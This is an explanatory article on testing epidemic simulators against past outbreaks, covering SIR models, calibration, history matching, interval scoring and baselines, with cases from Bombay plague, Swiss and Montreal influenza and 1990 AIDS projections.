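# Testing epidemic simulators against past outbreaks

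## What does it mean to test an epidemic simulator on a past outbreak?

An epidemic simulator is a computer program that generates the course of an epidemic from assumptions about infection, contact and behaviour. Health agencies use simulators to estimate how many people a disease will reach and how much a measure such as closing schools or isolating the sick would slow it. Modellers test a simulator on a past outbreak by running it for that outbreak and comparing its output with the record. This is usually called a retrospective test or a hindcast.

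Simulators need to be tested on past outbreaks because governments have to choose their measures while an epidemic is still growing, before anyone can check a simulator's numbers against the outcome. On 5 June 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published computer-generated scenarios for an Ebola outbreak in Central Africa. *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that they ranged from 10,000 cases to more than 20,000, depending on how quickly infected people went into isolation. The time horizon was three months, according to the ABC News headline *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026). An official deciding that week how many treatment beds to send had no way to check those figures. It is also hard to recognise the peak of an outbreak while it is happening. The UN thought it too early to say whether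 this one had peaked, according to *UN says it's too early to say*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre.

What an official can ask is whether the program has ever got an epidemic right before.

### The SIR model and R0

Many simulators elaborate on three equations that are almost a century old. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, sorted a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and can pass it on, and people who have recovered or died. Modern textbooks call these groups susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed or recovered (R), and write the equations like this, with N for the whole population:

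dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Each line gives the daily change in one group. The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per day. It grows with the number of infected people and with the share of the population they can still infect, and whatever leaves S enters I. The term γI is the number who recover or die per day. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, an infected person stays infectious for five days on average and, while everyone else is still susceptible, infects one other person every two days. That makes 2.5 infections per case. This number, β/γ, is the reproduction number R0: the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. (The R in R0 has nothing to do with the R for removed.)

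An outbreak cannot take off unless R0 is above 1. With an R0 of 2.5, it grows until 60% of the population has caught the disease. After that, too few susceptible people remain for each case to replace itself, but infections continue because many people are still infectious. Kermack and McKendrick derived an equation for the final share infected, p. In modern notation, and with only a few initial cases, it is −ln(1 − p) = R0 × p. For an R0 of 2.5, p is about 89%, so about 11% of the population never catches the disease. This was a new result in 1927, when a common explanation was that epidemics ended because they ran out of susceptible people.

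The same paper includes an early comparison with a past outbreak. Kermack and McKendrick plotted a curve from their equations against weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906, and the two roughly agreed. To get the curve, they had to assume that human plague mirrored plague in rats and that every rat on the island was equally likely to catch it. They wrote that none of their assumptions strictly held and warned readers not to deduce the real values of the constants from the fit, which anticipated much of the later argument about retrospective tests.

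### From equations to simulated people

The SIR equations treat people as interchangeable. They use a single number for contact, so a modeller can't use them to compare closing schools with closing offices. An individual-based model (also called an agent-based model) represents each person separately, with a household, school or workplace. In *Agent-Based Modelling*, Shoukat and Moghadas (2020) describe how these models work. At each step in simulated time, the program determines who meets whom. When a susceptible person meets an infectious one, it draws a random number to decide whether the infection passes. If it does, the program draws more random numbers to set the new case's incubation and infectious periods.

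Covasim, a COVID-19 simulator used in more than a dozen countries, is a fair example of the scale of these simulators. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which 225,000 simulated people represent the 2.25 million residents of the Seattle area. The simulated people have separate networks of contacts at home, at work, at school and in the community.

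This realism makes the simulator harder to use. Two runs with identical settings give different epidemics because the random draws differ, so modellers have to run the program many times and look at the spread of results. They also can't enter R0 directly. Instead, they adjust the chance of infection per contact until simulated cases infect the desired number of others. There are also more settings to adjust. Covasim's developers tuned four for Seattle: the chance of infection per contact, the drop in transmission at work and in the community after 23 March 2020, the drop in transmission in care homes, and how much more likely people with symptoms were to get a test.

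### Calibration, verification and validation

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches chosen data. Verification means checking that the code does what its developers intended. Validation means checking that the output agrees with the real world well enough for a stated use. Modellers use these terms inconsistently. O'Gara and colleagues use "calibration" for the whole series of tests that show a model can reproduce observed trends, while Shoukat and Moghadas treat calibration as part of validation. The distinctions are useful because a program can pass one check and fail another.

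In an invented town of 10,000 people, blood tests after an outbreak show that 3,700 caught the disease. A modeller writes an SIR program with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2. The code is correct and gives about 8,900 infections, as the final-size equation requires. The program therefore passes verification, but it fails validation because its total is far above 3,700. Perhaps people stayed at home once they heard of the first deaths, which the program cannot represent.

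A colleague writes the same program but types 0.4 for γ by mistake. Her simulated patients recover in two and a half days instead of five, and R0 falls to 1.25. Because of this error, the program gives about 3,700 infections, which matches the town almost perfectly. She couldn't tell from the output that anything was wrong, since most programs with bugs still produce results, as Shoukat and Moghadas point out.

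The first modeller can also get 3,700 by calibrating his model, halving β to 0.25. But he chose that value to match the total, so the match tells him very little. Early in the outbreak, cases double about every seven days in the mistyped program and about every fourteen in the calibrated one, so weekly case counts could distinguish the two even though they give the same final total.

Verification needs no outbreak data. Cooley and Solano, in *Agent-Based Model (ABM) Validation Considerations*, recommend test cases with easily predicted outcomes, which the modeller reruns after every major change to the code. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (2026), which describes software that lets AI agents operate epidemic models, includes one such test in its checklist. The test confirms that an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 and no vaccination infects roughly 85 to 90% of people. That range is right,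 but the checklist ties it to the expression 1 − 1/R0, which equals 60% and gives the share infected by the time the epidemic starts to decline, not the final share, so an agent that took the formula literally would reject a correct program.

Validation does require comparison with the real world, and Cooley and Solano pass on a useful division of validity into three kinds. A model has replicative validity if it matches data that the real system has already produced, predictive validity if it matches data collected afterwards, and structural validity if it also works by the same process as the real system. A retrospective test bears most directly on replicative validity. The mistyped program has replicative validity for the town's total, even though its structure is wrong. *Model transparency and validation* (2012), from a task force of two health-research societies, nonetheless ranks comparison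 with real results, along with prediction of later events, as the strongest form of validation.

A mismatch can be as hard to interpret as a match. Chance partly determines both the course of the epidemic and the simulator's output, so nobody should expect exact agreement. Cooley and Solano add that a correct model can disagree with the data because the data are wrong. Data collected during an epidemic often are wrong, since official counts leave out everyone who never took a test.

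### Three things people call "reproducing"

Someone who reports reproducing a simulator's results may mean only that they ran the same code again and got the same numbers. This requires the same software environment and, because the simulator makes random draws, the same stream of random numbers. A match shows that the published figures came from the published code.

Rebuilding the model independently from its description is more demanding. A small team of modellers did this during the COVID-19 pandemic with a simulator that had helped to shape British lockdown policy, developed at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). The LSHTM simulator counts people by age group and county. The team wrote an individual-based model instead and ran it for Rutland, an English county with 39,697 residents. They had hoped to work from the published paper alone, but had to consult the code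 too.

Their first comparison failed badly. Some runs of the LSHTM simulator produced no epidemic, and the team traced this to a bug in how the simulator placed the first infections, which the LSHTM modellers had already found independently. With the bug fixed, the two programs gave similar figures for cases, deaths and the date of the peak, both with and without restrictions on contact, but the LSHTM results fell outside the rebuilt model's 95% range more often than they should have.

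So rebuilding a simulator can catch errors that a rerun would repeat. But the exercise compared the two programs only with each other, not with the British epidemic, so it could not expose false assumptions that they shared. The LSHTM simulator treats each county as isolated from its neighbours and starts the infection in London slightly earlier than elsewhere. The rebuilt model kept both assumptions. The team pointed out that people do cross county lines, and that Britain's first confirmed cases were in York and then Brighton.

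Reproducing a real epidemic means generating output that matches what happened to actual people. It is the only one of these achievements that counts as a retrospective test.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

What a match or a miss can show also depends on the kind of statement the modellers made. A forecast describes what will happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) explains that the two treat uncertainty differently. A forecaster who does not know how people will behave has to include that uncertainty in the forecast, whereas a scenario modeller can set behaviour as a condition, usually without giving a probability that the condition will come true. Official discussions often blur this distinction. At a workshop recorded in *Redefining pandemic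 preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London complained that people lump several kinds of statement together as "forecasts". He used "projection" more narrowly, for a continuation of present conditions.

The CDC's Ebola figures were scenario projections. If the outbreak had ended at 6,000 cases, we couldn't have told from the total alone whether the model had exaggerated the spread or health workers had isolated patients faster than any of the scenarios assumed. A forecast of 10,000 to 20,000 cases would have been wrong in either case.

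This makes scenario projections hard to prove wrong, though not impossible. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two sources of error in projections that several teams had made for the United States. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before a new variant overturned their assumptions. The researchers discarded the weeks after such a variant took over, then kept only the scenarios closest to events, which left 31% of the material. On that part, the teams' combined 95% ranges for hospital admissions contained the true figure about 80% of the time. The typical single model clearly failed, since its 95% ranges contained the true figure only 42% of the time.

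The method depends on someone being able to judge which scenario came closest to what happened. Howerton and colleagues could do this for vaccination coverage because they had records, but they could not do it for the rounds that varied restrictions on contact. Those rounds tested the assumptions that matter most to a government choosing between restrictions. Runge and colleagues suggest a way around this problem. If modellers choose scenarios that span the main uncertainties and assign each one a probability, the combination becomes a forecast that anyone can score.

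A retrospective test is run after an outbreak is over, so modellers can look up when schools closed and how many people were vaccinated, and give the simulator those facts instead of guesses. If the output still does not match the outbreak, they can no longer blame a wrong assumption about policy. However, they still cannot look up how the epidemic would have gone under a different policy.

### The two claims

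People who call for retrospective tests usually make two claims. The first, about evidence, is that a simulator's success or failure on a past outbreak is a good guide to whether to trust its output. The second, about policy, is that governments should not rely on a simulator until it has passed such a test. The best-known case is CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulator that informed British decisions in 2020.

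The claim about evidence depends on how easily a bad simulator could pass. In the invented town, a typing error was enough to let one pass, though the test there was a single number. The claim about policy depends on this and on what officials would do in the meantime. They have to decide anyway, and without a simulator they would rely on their own untested guesses about how the disease spreads. Someone could accept the claim about evidence but reject the one about policy, because a new disease has no past outbreaks to test on. Someone might also think a pass shows rather little and still insist on the test, because a simulator that cannot reproduce an epidemic even when its developers know the answer has a problem they should explain.

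## How is a retrospective test carried out, step by step?

Most of the work in a retrospective test comes before anyone compares the simulator's output with the outbreak's record. The modeller has to pick an outbreak, decide how the simulator works and which data to calibrate it on, and convert its infections into the kind of cases doctors report. Each choice can make the test easier or harder to pass. Many modellers never run a test. According to *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026), a review of 536 individual-based COVID-19 studies, 49% reported calibrating their model and only 35% reported validating it.

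### Choosing the outbreak

In *Reconstructing the 2003/2004 H3N2 influenza epidemic in Switzerland*, Smieszek, Balmer and colleagues (2011) proposed using ordinary seasonal influenza, for which recent data exist, to test simulators meant to prepare a country for the next pandemic. They argued that old epidemics, such as the influenza pandemic of 1918, are weak tests because people now travel and meet in very different ways. However, seasonal influenza is more complicated than a pandemic, because many people already have some immunity and several strains often circulate at once.

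The modellers wanted a season with one dominant strain, because the doctors' reports did not distinguish between strains. Only three of the eleven Swiss seasons between 1995 and 2006 qualified. They picked 2003–04, when 225 of 228 analysed samples were H3N2. That epidemic also spread across the country in a clear pattern, from Geneva in the west towards the east. Germany and Italy had a late and mild season, so the modellers could largely ignore infections from across those borders.

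These are sensible reasons, but leaving out the eight seasons with a mixture of strains also made the test easier. A simulator that passes it could still fail in such seasons, which health agencies have to deal with too.

### Fixing the structure and holding data back

The modeller then fixes the simulator's structure, meaning the rules for who meets whom and how an infection develops. Smieszek and colleagues took the simulated people from the Swiss census and those people's daily movements from a transport simulator. They put workers into groups of about ten and pupils into classes of 20, and set the number of contacts per day from surveys in ten European countries. None of these numbers came from the 2003–04 epidemic. A modeller who builds the structure to suit an outbreak can no longer use that outbreak to test it.

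The modeller then estimates the remaining parameters, which nobody can look up, by calibrating the simulator to outbreak data. Some observations, called held-out data, are kept out of this calibration and used only to judge the result. For example, a modeller can calibrate on the early weeks of an epidemic and test on the later ones, or calibrate on national totals and test on the spread between regions. A different epidemic is usually a harder test, because two parts of the same epidemic share a virus strain and a population with the same immunity.

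Modellers can easily lose the separation between calibration data and held-out data. If they check the simulator against the held-out data, change it and check again, they have used the held-out data for calibration.

*Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE* (Vernon, Owen and colleagues, 2022) tests JUNE, a COVID-19 simulator that represents each of the roughly 55 million residents of England. The team first matched JUNE to deaths up to the end of August 2020, then checked whether it could follow the second wave when they varied five more parameters, including the effect of the November lockdown and the infectiousness of a new variant. The simulated wave came reasonably close, though it perhaps took off too late, in early September, and partly overshot in November and December. Because the team used second-wave deaths to narrow down those five parameters, the exercise showed that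 they could fit JUNE to the second wave, but not that JUNE would have predicted it.

### Turning infections into reported cases

A simulator produces numbers of infections, whereas surveillance systems count people who saw a doctor, tested positive or died. The modeller needs a rule for converting simulated infections into surveillance counts, which statisticians call an observation model.

In the Swiss simulator, 14.9% of the population caught influenza. Smieszek and colleagues assumed that half of the infected became clearly ill, and estimated that doctors diagnosed about a third of the ill. Doctors would therefore have diagnosed about 2.5% of the population, in line with the 2 to 3% who see a doctor with influenza-like symptoms in a typical Swiss season. But only the 2.5% can be compared with reported cases. If 20% of the population had caught influenza and doctors had diagnosed a quarter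 of the ill, they would have reported the same number of cases. A survey of antibodies in people's blood could have shown how many were infected, but Switzerland had none for that season.

The share of infections that doctors report can also change during an outbreak. Swiss reports dropped in the first week of 2004, while the simulator showed far more cases than doctors reported. Schools had closed for Christmas, so children may have infected fewer people. But people on holiday don't need a sick note, so fewer of the ill may have gone to a doctor. Smieszek and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, so they left that week out of the calibration. Vernon and colleagues had a similar problem with COVID-19 because the supply of tests kept changing during the first wave and hospitals recorded admissions with varying care, so they compared JUNE with deaths instead.

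### Calibrating by ruling values out

To calibrate a simulator, Vernon and colleagues used history matching, in which the modeller discards the parameter values that clearly do not fit and keeps all the others, instead of searching for the closest fit. They argue that one good fit is not enough for making predictions, because quite different values may fit about as well.

This requires checking a huge number of combinations, and simulators are slow. A single run of JUNE for the whole of England took about 10 hours on 64 processor cores. So the modeller runs the simulator for a small, well-spread set of values and uses the results to build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the output for other values and attaches a margin of error. For each combination, the modeller then calculates an implausibility:

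I = |observed − predicted| / √(emulator variance + observation variance + discrepancy variance)

The emulator variance reflects uncertainty about what the simulator would produce, and the observation variance reflects errors in the data. The discrepancy variance accounts for the difference that would remain between the simulator and reality even with the best parameter values. Modellers commonly discard parameter combinations with an implausibility above 3. They then run the simulator again within the remaining region, build a more accurate emulator and repeat the process.

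Suppose an outbreak caused 100 deaths and the emulator predicts 114 for some combination. If the standard deviations are 2 for the emulator, 3 for the death count and 6 for the discrepancy, the square root of the summed variances is 7. The implausibility is 14/7 = 2, so the modeller keeps the combination. A modeller who assumed perfect data and a perfect simulator would divide by 2 instead, get an implausibility of 7 and reject the combination.

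O'Gara and colleagues used history matching to calibrate Covasim for Seattle. They chose 40 values for each of the four uncertain parameters, which gives 2.56 million combinations. At 30 seconds a run, running each combination once would have taken almost two and a half years. Instead they ran 50 combinations per round, at least 20 times each. They compared the results with diagnoses and deaths up to three dates between April and June 2020, and with estimates of active infections. After the first round, 7.2% of the combinations remained, and after the fourth, 0.8%. They then used a further statistical step to find the values within the remaining region that best matched the daily figures. The history matching took 5,300 runs, while Covasim's developers had used more than 100,000 for the original calibration.

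O'Gara and colleagues also used the repeated runs to look for values that match the data on average across random draws. The developers had collected individual runs that matched, and a single run can match partly by luck.

The team set both the discrepancy and the observation error to zero, partly because many of the developers' runs had already matched the data. This makes the search stricter, but it rests on the generous assumption that Covasim would be accurate with the right parameter values. The team also describes its final match as "out of sample" because the last 50 runs used new random draws. For a retrospective test, "out of sample" should mean that some data were held out of the calibration, but the team compared these runs with the same Seattle data that had guided it.

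### Deciding what has to match

The modeller also has to say which features of the outbreak the simulator should reproduce. In *A Simulation Optimization Approach to Epidemic Forecasting*, Nsoesie, Beckman and colleagues (2013) chose three that are useful to health officials: the day of the peak, the number of people infected at the peak and the total number infected. They tried their method only on computer-generated epidemics. This is a useful preliminary test because the modeller knows the true parameter values and can check whether the method recovers them, but it can't show that the simulator resembles a real outbreak.

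Smieszek and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle whether a simulator is valid. They see validation as an argument in which people must agree on which aspects of reality the simulator should reproduce and what counts as reproducing them. On this view, a close statistical fit to the epidemic curve proves little by itself, and each further feature the simulator reproduces adds some support.

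They based their own case on several features of the Swiss epidemic. Except in the week after Christmas, the simulated curve followed the reported one well until the end of January 2004, then fell too quickly. This is fairly weak evidence, because they had calibrated the simulator on the same curve and chosen the week boundaries that gave the best fit. One of their explanations for the quick fall is that infections kept arriving from Germany and Italy late in the season, although they had picked 2003–04 partly to avoid that problem.

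The infection rates by age also looked realistic. In the simulator, 33% of people under 20 caught influenza, compared with 9.5% of adults. Blood tests from past epidemics in Michigan and Seattle show a similar contrast, but the modellers had built in part of the simulator's contrast by assuming that adults were only half as likely to catch the virus from a contact.

The simulated geographic spread is more convincing. The epidemic moved from west to east and reached the main cities with roughly the right delays. Smieszek and colleagues started the simulation from the 293 cases that doctors reported in early December, when the outbreak was well under way only around Geneva, and they acknowledged that the pattern depended on this starting point. But they did not adjust anything to make the infection travel onwards at the right speed, or fit the timing of infections by age. The average age of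 doctors' patients rose by about 0.10 years per day during the epidemic, compared with about 0.08 in the simulation. Children probably caught the virus first because they have more contacts.

Smieszek and colleagues called their reconstruction a starting point and recommended trying the simulator on more seasons.

### Running the simulator and scoring the result

Smieszek and colleagues ran their simulator 30 times to allow for the random draws. With 100 runs, a modeller can drop the ten highest and ten lowest results for a given week and report the range of the rest as an 80% interval. If all the runs use the same parameter values, this interval covers only uncertainty from chance. To include uncertainty about the parameters, the modeller has to vary them between runs, for instance by drawing from the parameter combinations that history matching has not ruled out.

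The next task is to score the interval against what happened. It would be easy to count how often the intervals contain the true figure, but a forecaster could do well on that count with enormous intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the interval score, which takes width into account. For an interval from l to u and an observed value y, it is:

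score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

Here α is the share of outcomes that the interval should miss, so it is 0.2 for an 80% interval and the penalty factor 2/α is 10. Lower scores are better. Suppose a simulator gives an 80% interval of 40 to 80 cases and the real number is 100. The interval is 40 wide and misses by 20, so it scores 40 + 10 × 20 = 240. An interval of 20 to 120 contains the outcome and scores only its width, 100. If the real number had been 60, both intervals would have contained it, and the narrow one would have scored 40 and the wide one 100.

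The score is what statisticians call proper, meaning that a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one case adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 10 if the outcome lies above the interval. This improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the forecaster does best by reporting the interval that they believe has exactly a 10% chance of missing the outcome on each side.

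One interval describes a forecast only roughly, so Bracher and colleagues recommend the weighted interval score, which combines intervals at several levels with the error of the median forecast. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathers forecasts from many teams in the United States, asks for 11 intervals.

The choice of score can change which forecast ranks best. Bracher and colleagues give an example in which two forecasts average 60 and 80, and the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The forecast of 60 does better on this score because it is more spread out and so gave 190 a higher probability. The forecast of 80 does better on the weighted interval score because it is closer. If the numbers were hospital beds, a hospital relying on either forecast would have been badly short, but less so with the forecast of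 80. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, adjust the score to how people will use the forecast.

### Comparing with a simple baseline

A score of 240 means little until we know how well someone could have done without a simulator. The modeller should therefore score a simple baseline on the same data, such as the assumption that next week will be like this week. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) uses a simple regression as its baseline and reports a skill score:

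skill = 100 × (1 − model's average score / baseline's average score)

A model with an average error of 80 has a skill of 20% if the baseline's average error is 100. A negative skill means that the baseline did better.

A model looks better when it is compared with an easy baseline. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which includes a contest to predict simulated epidemics, 19 models beat a simple statistical baseline, but only 7 beat a forecast from the SIR equations. The SIR forecast had an advantage because the simulated disease followed an SIR model and the contestants knew its parameters. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a collection of epidemic datasets for comparing forecasting methods, notes that simple methods can also be competitive on real data.

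### A full test: influenza in Montreal

Hyder, Buckeridge and Leung (2013), in *Predictive Validation of an Influenza Spread Model*, took a simulator through nearly all of these steps. They believed that nobody had tested whether a complex influenza simulator could predict seasons that its modellers had not fitted it to. They adapted an individual-based influenza model by Neil Ferguson and colleagues, the forerunner of CovidSim, to the Montreal area and calibrated it on the 1998–99 season. They then used it to predict six later seasons, up to 2005–06. They skipped 2000–01 because influenza B dominated that season and they had no other influenza B season to calibrate on.

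For each season, the researchers entered that year's vaccination coverage, which rose from 16% of the simulated population in 1998–99 to 34% in 2005–06. They had to estimate some of the age-group figures. They made every prediction with two infectiousness profiles, which describe how infectious a person is at each point after infection. One was the general profile from Ferguson's model, and the other came from experiments with a particular strain, influenza A (H1N1). This let them see how much an official would gain from knowing the strain in advance. They left the other disease parameters at their 1998–99 values because they reasoned that a simulator that captures how influenza spreads should need only these changes to predict a new season.

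Hyder and colleagues used weekly counts of laboratory samples that tested positive for influenza in the province of Quebec. The peak week of 1998–99 had only 61, while the simulator counted every infection in greater Montreal. To compare the two, they multiplied the simulated curve by a scaling factor, θ, which they estimated from the data along with the transmission parameters. With the general profile, θ was about 0.0003, or roughly one positive sample for every 3,000 infections.

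They needed θ because the simulator could not predict the number of positive samples on its own. The factor can also hide errors, since a simulator with twice as many infections and half the θ produces the same curve. This was a problem in Montreal. About 5% of adults fell ill in the simulated 1998–99 season under the general profile and about 24% under the strain-specific profile, yet both versions fitted the laboratory data about equally well.

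The team made static forecasts using the θ from 1998–99. They also made dynamic forecasts, re-estimating θ each week from the new season's samples, as a health department could do during an epidemic.

They also shifted each simulated curve in time so that it took off in the same week as the real epidemic. They dated the take-off by the first two consecutive weeks with at least five positive samples. This alignment meant the test could not show whether the simulator predicted when the season would start, only how well it predicted the epidemic's course once it was visibly under way.

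Static forecasts missed the peak week by at most three weeks, and dynamic forecasts by up to six. Multiplying a curve by a constant does not move its peak, so the new data probably made the timing worse by changing θ, which affects when the simulated curve reaches five positive samples and therefore how far the modellers shifted it.

The static forecasts of the peak's height were within about 20% of the truth in half the seasons and off by more than 40% in the other half. The largest error, 95%, was in 2002–03, which had the lowest peak, at 28 positive samples. Dynamic forecasts did about as well at first and improved as more data came in. *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, a study of Hong Kong, counts a forecast of the peak as accurate if the timing is within one week and the height within 25%. By that standard, the static forecasts would fail on height in half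 of the Montreal seasons.

The forecasts were least accurate on duration. The real epidemics lasted 17 to 23 weeks, and the simulated ones were up to 8 weeks too short in the static forecasts and up to 14 weeks too short in the dynamic ones. Knowing the strain made little difference to any of these results.

Hyder and colleagues concluded that reliable and timely forecasts were possible, at least for the peak. They did not compare their simulator with a simple baseline, but the seasonal figures they published are enough to work one out. One such baseline would assume that every season repeats 1998–99, with a peak in the ninth week, 61 positive samples that week and a duration of 16 weeks.

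| Measure | Simulator (static forecasts) | Repeating 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak week | wrong by up to 3 weeks | wrong by up to 4 weeks |
| Peak height | within about 20% in 3 of 6 seasons, worst error 95% | within 20% in 2 of 6 seasons, worst error 118% |
| Duration | too short by up to 8 weeks | too short by up to 7 weeks |

With only six seasons, small differences in this table could easily be due to chance. Still, the official would have done almost as well without the simulator. Unlike the baseline, the simulator can estimate what would happen if the city vaccinated more children. But apart from the start of each season, the vaccination figures were the only new information that the static forecasts used, and the forecasts hardly improved on a method that ignored vaccination. The test therefore gives an official little reason to trust those estimates.

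## Can a wrong model reproduce a past epidemic?

A wrong model can reproduce a past epidemic fairly easily. The Montreal simulator fitted the 1998–99 laboratory samples about equally well whether 5% or 24% of adults fell ill, and at least one of those figures must be badly wrong. An older case shows more clearly how this can happen, because its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

### Plague in Bombay

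Kermack and McKendrick's 1927 curve for plague deaths in Bombay is the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology, according to Bacaër (2012), in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*. Its formula is:

deaths per week = 890 / cosh²(0.2t − 3.4)

Here t is the number of weeks since the middle of December 1905. The function cosh equals 1 at zero and grows on either side, so the curve of weekly deaths peaks at 890 in week 17 and is symmetric about that peak. The formula approximates the SIR equations when the epidemic reaches only a small part of the population. The fit was fairly close, although Kermack and McKendrick wrote that "a close fit is not to be expected".

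The curve has three fitted numbers, but the SIR model has four unknowns: how many people were at risk at the start, how many were already infected, how quickly they passed plague on and how quickly they recovered or died. Bacaër therefore assumed that the epidemic started with a single case. He found that the curve then implies that about 57,000 people were at risk, in a city of roughly a million, that each case was infectious for 1.6 days and that R0 was 1.09. He considered such values "quite unrealistic".

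Later work barely changes Bacaër's numbers. Earn, Park and Bolker (2024), in *Fitting Epidemic Models to Data*, found a small error in his algebra. Correcting it gives 53,300 people at risk, a mean infectious period of 1.77 days and an R0 of 1.10. Fitting a curve of the same form by computer moved the number at risk back to 57,400, with a 95% range of 26,000 to 88,800. Fitting the SIR equations directly, without the 1927 approximation, gave 49,200.

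Earn and colleagues found that the death counts hardly constrain the infectious period, because a wide range of values gives nearly identical fits. This complicates the argument against the model, because a defender could say that 1.6 days means nothing and pick a more believable value.

That doesn't help much. The curve adds up to about 8,900 deaths, and its early growth rate is about 0.4 a week. In the SIR model, the early growth rate depends on R0 and the infectious period D:

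growth rate = (R0 − 1)/D

If people with plague were infectious for a week, R0 would have to be 1.4. An SIR epidemic with that R0 ends after about 51% of the people at risk have caught the disease. If nearly every case is fatal, as Kermack and McKendrick assumed, 8,900 deaths mean only about 17,000 people were at risk, which is even harder to believe. If the whole city of a million were at risk, the epidemic would have to stop after infecting fewer than 1% of them, which requires an R0 of about 1.004 and an infectious period of about two hours.

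But in the model, an epidemic can end only when too few susceptible people remain. Reports from the time show that plague returned to Bombay every year from 1897 until at least 1911, in a marked seasonal pattern. Bacaër concluded that the season ended the 1906 epidemic. The regular timing is better evidence for this than the yearly return alone, since births and new arrivals can also bring an epidemic back by replacing the susceptible people it removed. Earn and colleagues agree that the SIR model is hard to justify for plague, but add that other factors, such as uneven contact between people, may have played a part.

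Both explanations fit the same curve, but they would have led to different decisions. In July 1906, an official who believed the SIR explanation could have expected the city to be safe until enough new susceptible people had arrived, while one who blamed the season would have started preparing for the next winter.

Implausible parameter values sometimes show that a model is wrong. Earn and colleagues fitted the 1927 formula, an approximation to the SIR equations, to daily deaths from influenza and pneumonia in Philadelphia in autumn 1918. The curve looked reasonable at a glance, but it implied an R0 of about 2,500 and an average interval of a year and a half between one infection and the next. The full SIR equations gave a similar-looking curve with an R0 of about 6.4 and an interval of 4.3 days. The formula gave the wrong values because the approximation is inaccurate when an epidemic reaches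 a large part of the population.

Checking fitted values against what doctors know about a disease is therefore an easy extra test, but it can't catch every error. Earn and colleagues also generated an artificial epidemic with an R0 of 5 and an infectious period of 7 days, then fitted the 1927 formula to it. The fit gave an R0 of 9.2 and an infectious period of 5.8 days. Neither estimate looks absurd, and a modeller fitting a real epidemic wouldn't have known the true values.

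### Why the data may not settle the parameters

The infectious period in Bombay is an example of a poorly identifiable parameter. A parameter is identifiable if the data narrow it to one value or a small range. The growth formula shows how a parameter can be poorly identifiable even when the model is correct.

Suppose cases of a new disease are growing at a rate of 0.2 a day, so that they double about every three and a half days. An SIR model with an R0 of 1.5 and an infectious period of 2.5 days fits this growth, because (1.5 − 1)/2.5 = 0.2. So does one with an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of 5 days, because (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, case counts can't distinguish the two models, however many are collected. But without control measures, the epidemic infects about 58% of the population if R0 is 1.5 and about 80% if it is 2.

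The two models also respond differently to restrictions. If a government cuts contacts by 40%, each case infects 0.9 others on average in the model with the lower R0, and the epidemic shrinks. In the model with the higher R0, each case still infects 1.2 others and the epidemic keeps growing. The government can't tell from a perfect fit to the first weeks which of these will happen.

A retrospective test can use the record of the whole epidemic. If someone has measured the share of people infected, the modeller can rule out one of the two models. But with only reported cases, the models may still be hard to tell apart, because a lower reporting rate can make the larger epidemic look the same size as the smaller one, as the scaling factor could in Montreal.

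The epidemics would still differ late in their decline, when cases halve about every 4.6 days with the lower R0 and about every 5.8 days with the higher one. A modeller with perfect records could use this difference to tell them apart, but in real records a school holiday or a change in testing could easily hide it. Statisticians call a parameter structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data could determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data can.

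Measuring one of the parameters separately is usually better than collecting more of the same data. Earn and colleagues typically fix the infectious period, because researchers can often estimate it from other sources, such as the course of illness in individual patients. In the example, if the infectious period is known to be 5 days, R0 must be 2. History matching does not solve the problem, but it lets the modeller see how far the projections of the remaining parameter combinations differ.

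### Farr's law and AIDS

The Bombay curve rises and falls symmetrically. People had noticed that epidemics often do this long before anyone had an equation for infection. Under Farr's law, which dates from 1840, new cases follow a bell-shaped curve, so a forecaster who accepts the law can calculate the rest of an epidemic from its first part.

In 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California forecast AIDS cases in the United States. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) reported their figures. New cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, the last year with complete data. Bregman and Langmuir projected 21,978 new cases for 1988, 21,604 for 1989 and 18,363 for 1990.

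The figure for 1988 is 1.137 times that for 1987, the figure for 1989 is 0.983 times that for 1988, and the figure for 1990 is 0.850 times that for 1989. These factors shrink by a constant proportion, about 13.5% a year, as they do on a bell curve. Continuing the pattern gives about 920 cases in 1995, and Bregman and Langmuir projected 921. They expected a total of about 200,000 cases by then.

The bell curve fitted the six years of data closely, but the medical journal that published the study printed two critical editorials alongside it, by researchers at the CDC and the National Cancer Institute. The editor defended publication, saying that three "world-class" reviewers had urged it and that only time would tell.

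By the end of January 1990 the CDC had counted 121,645 cases, so the projection implied only about 78,000 more. The count passed 200,000 by the end of 1991, less than two years later, and 500,000 in 1995. The CDC broadened its definition of AIDS in 1993, which accounts for some of the later increase but none of the cases counted before then.

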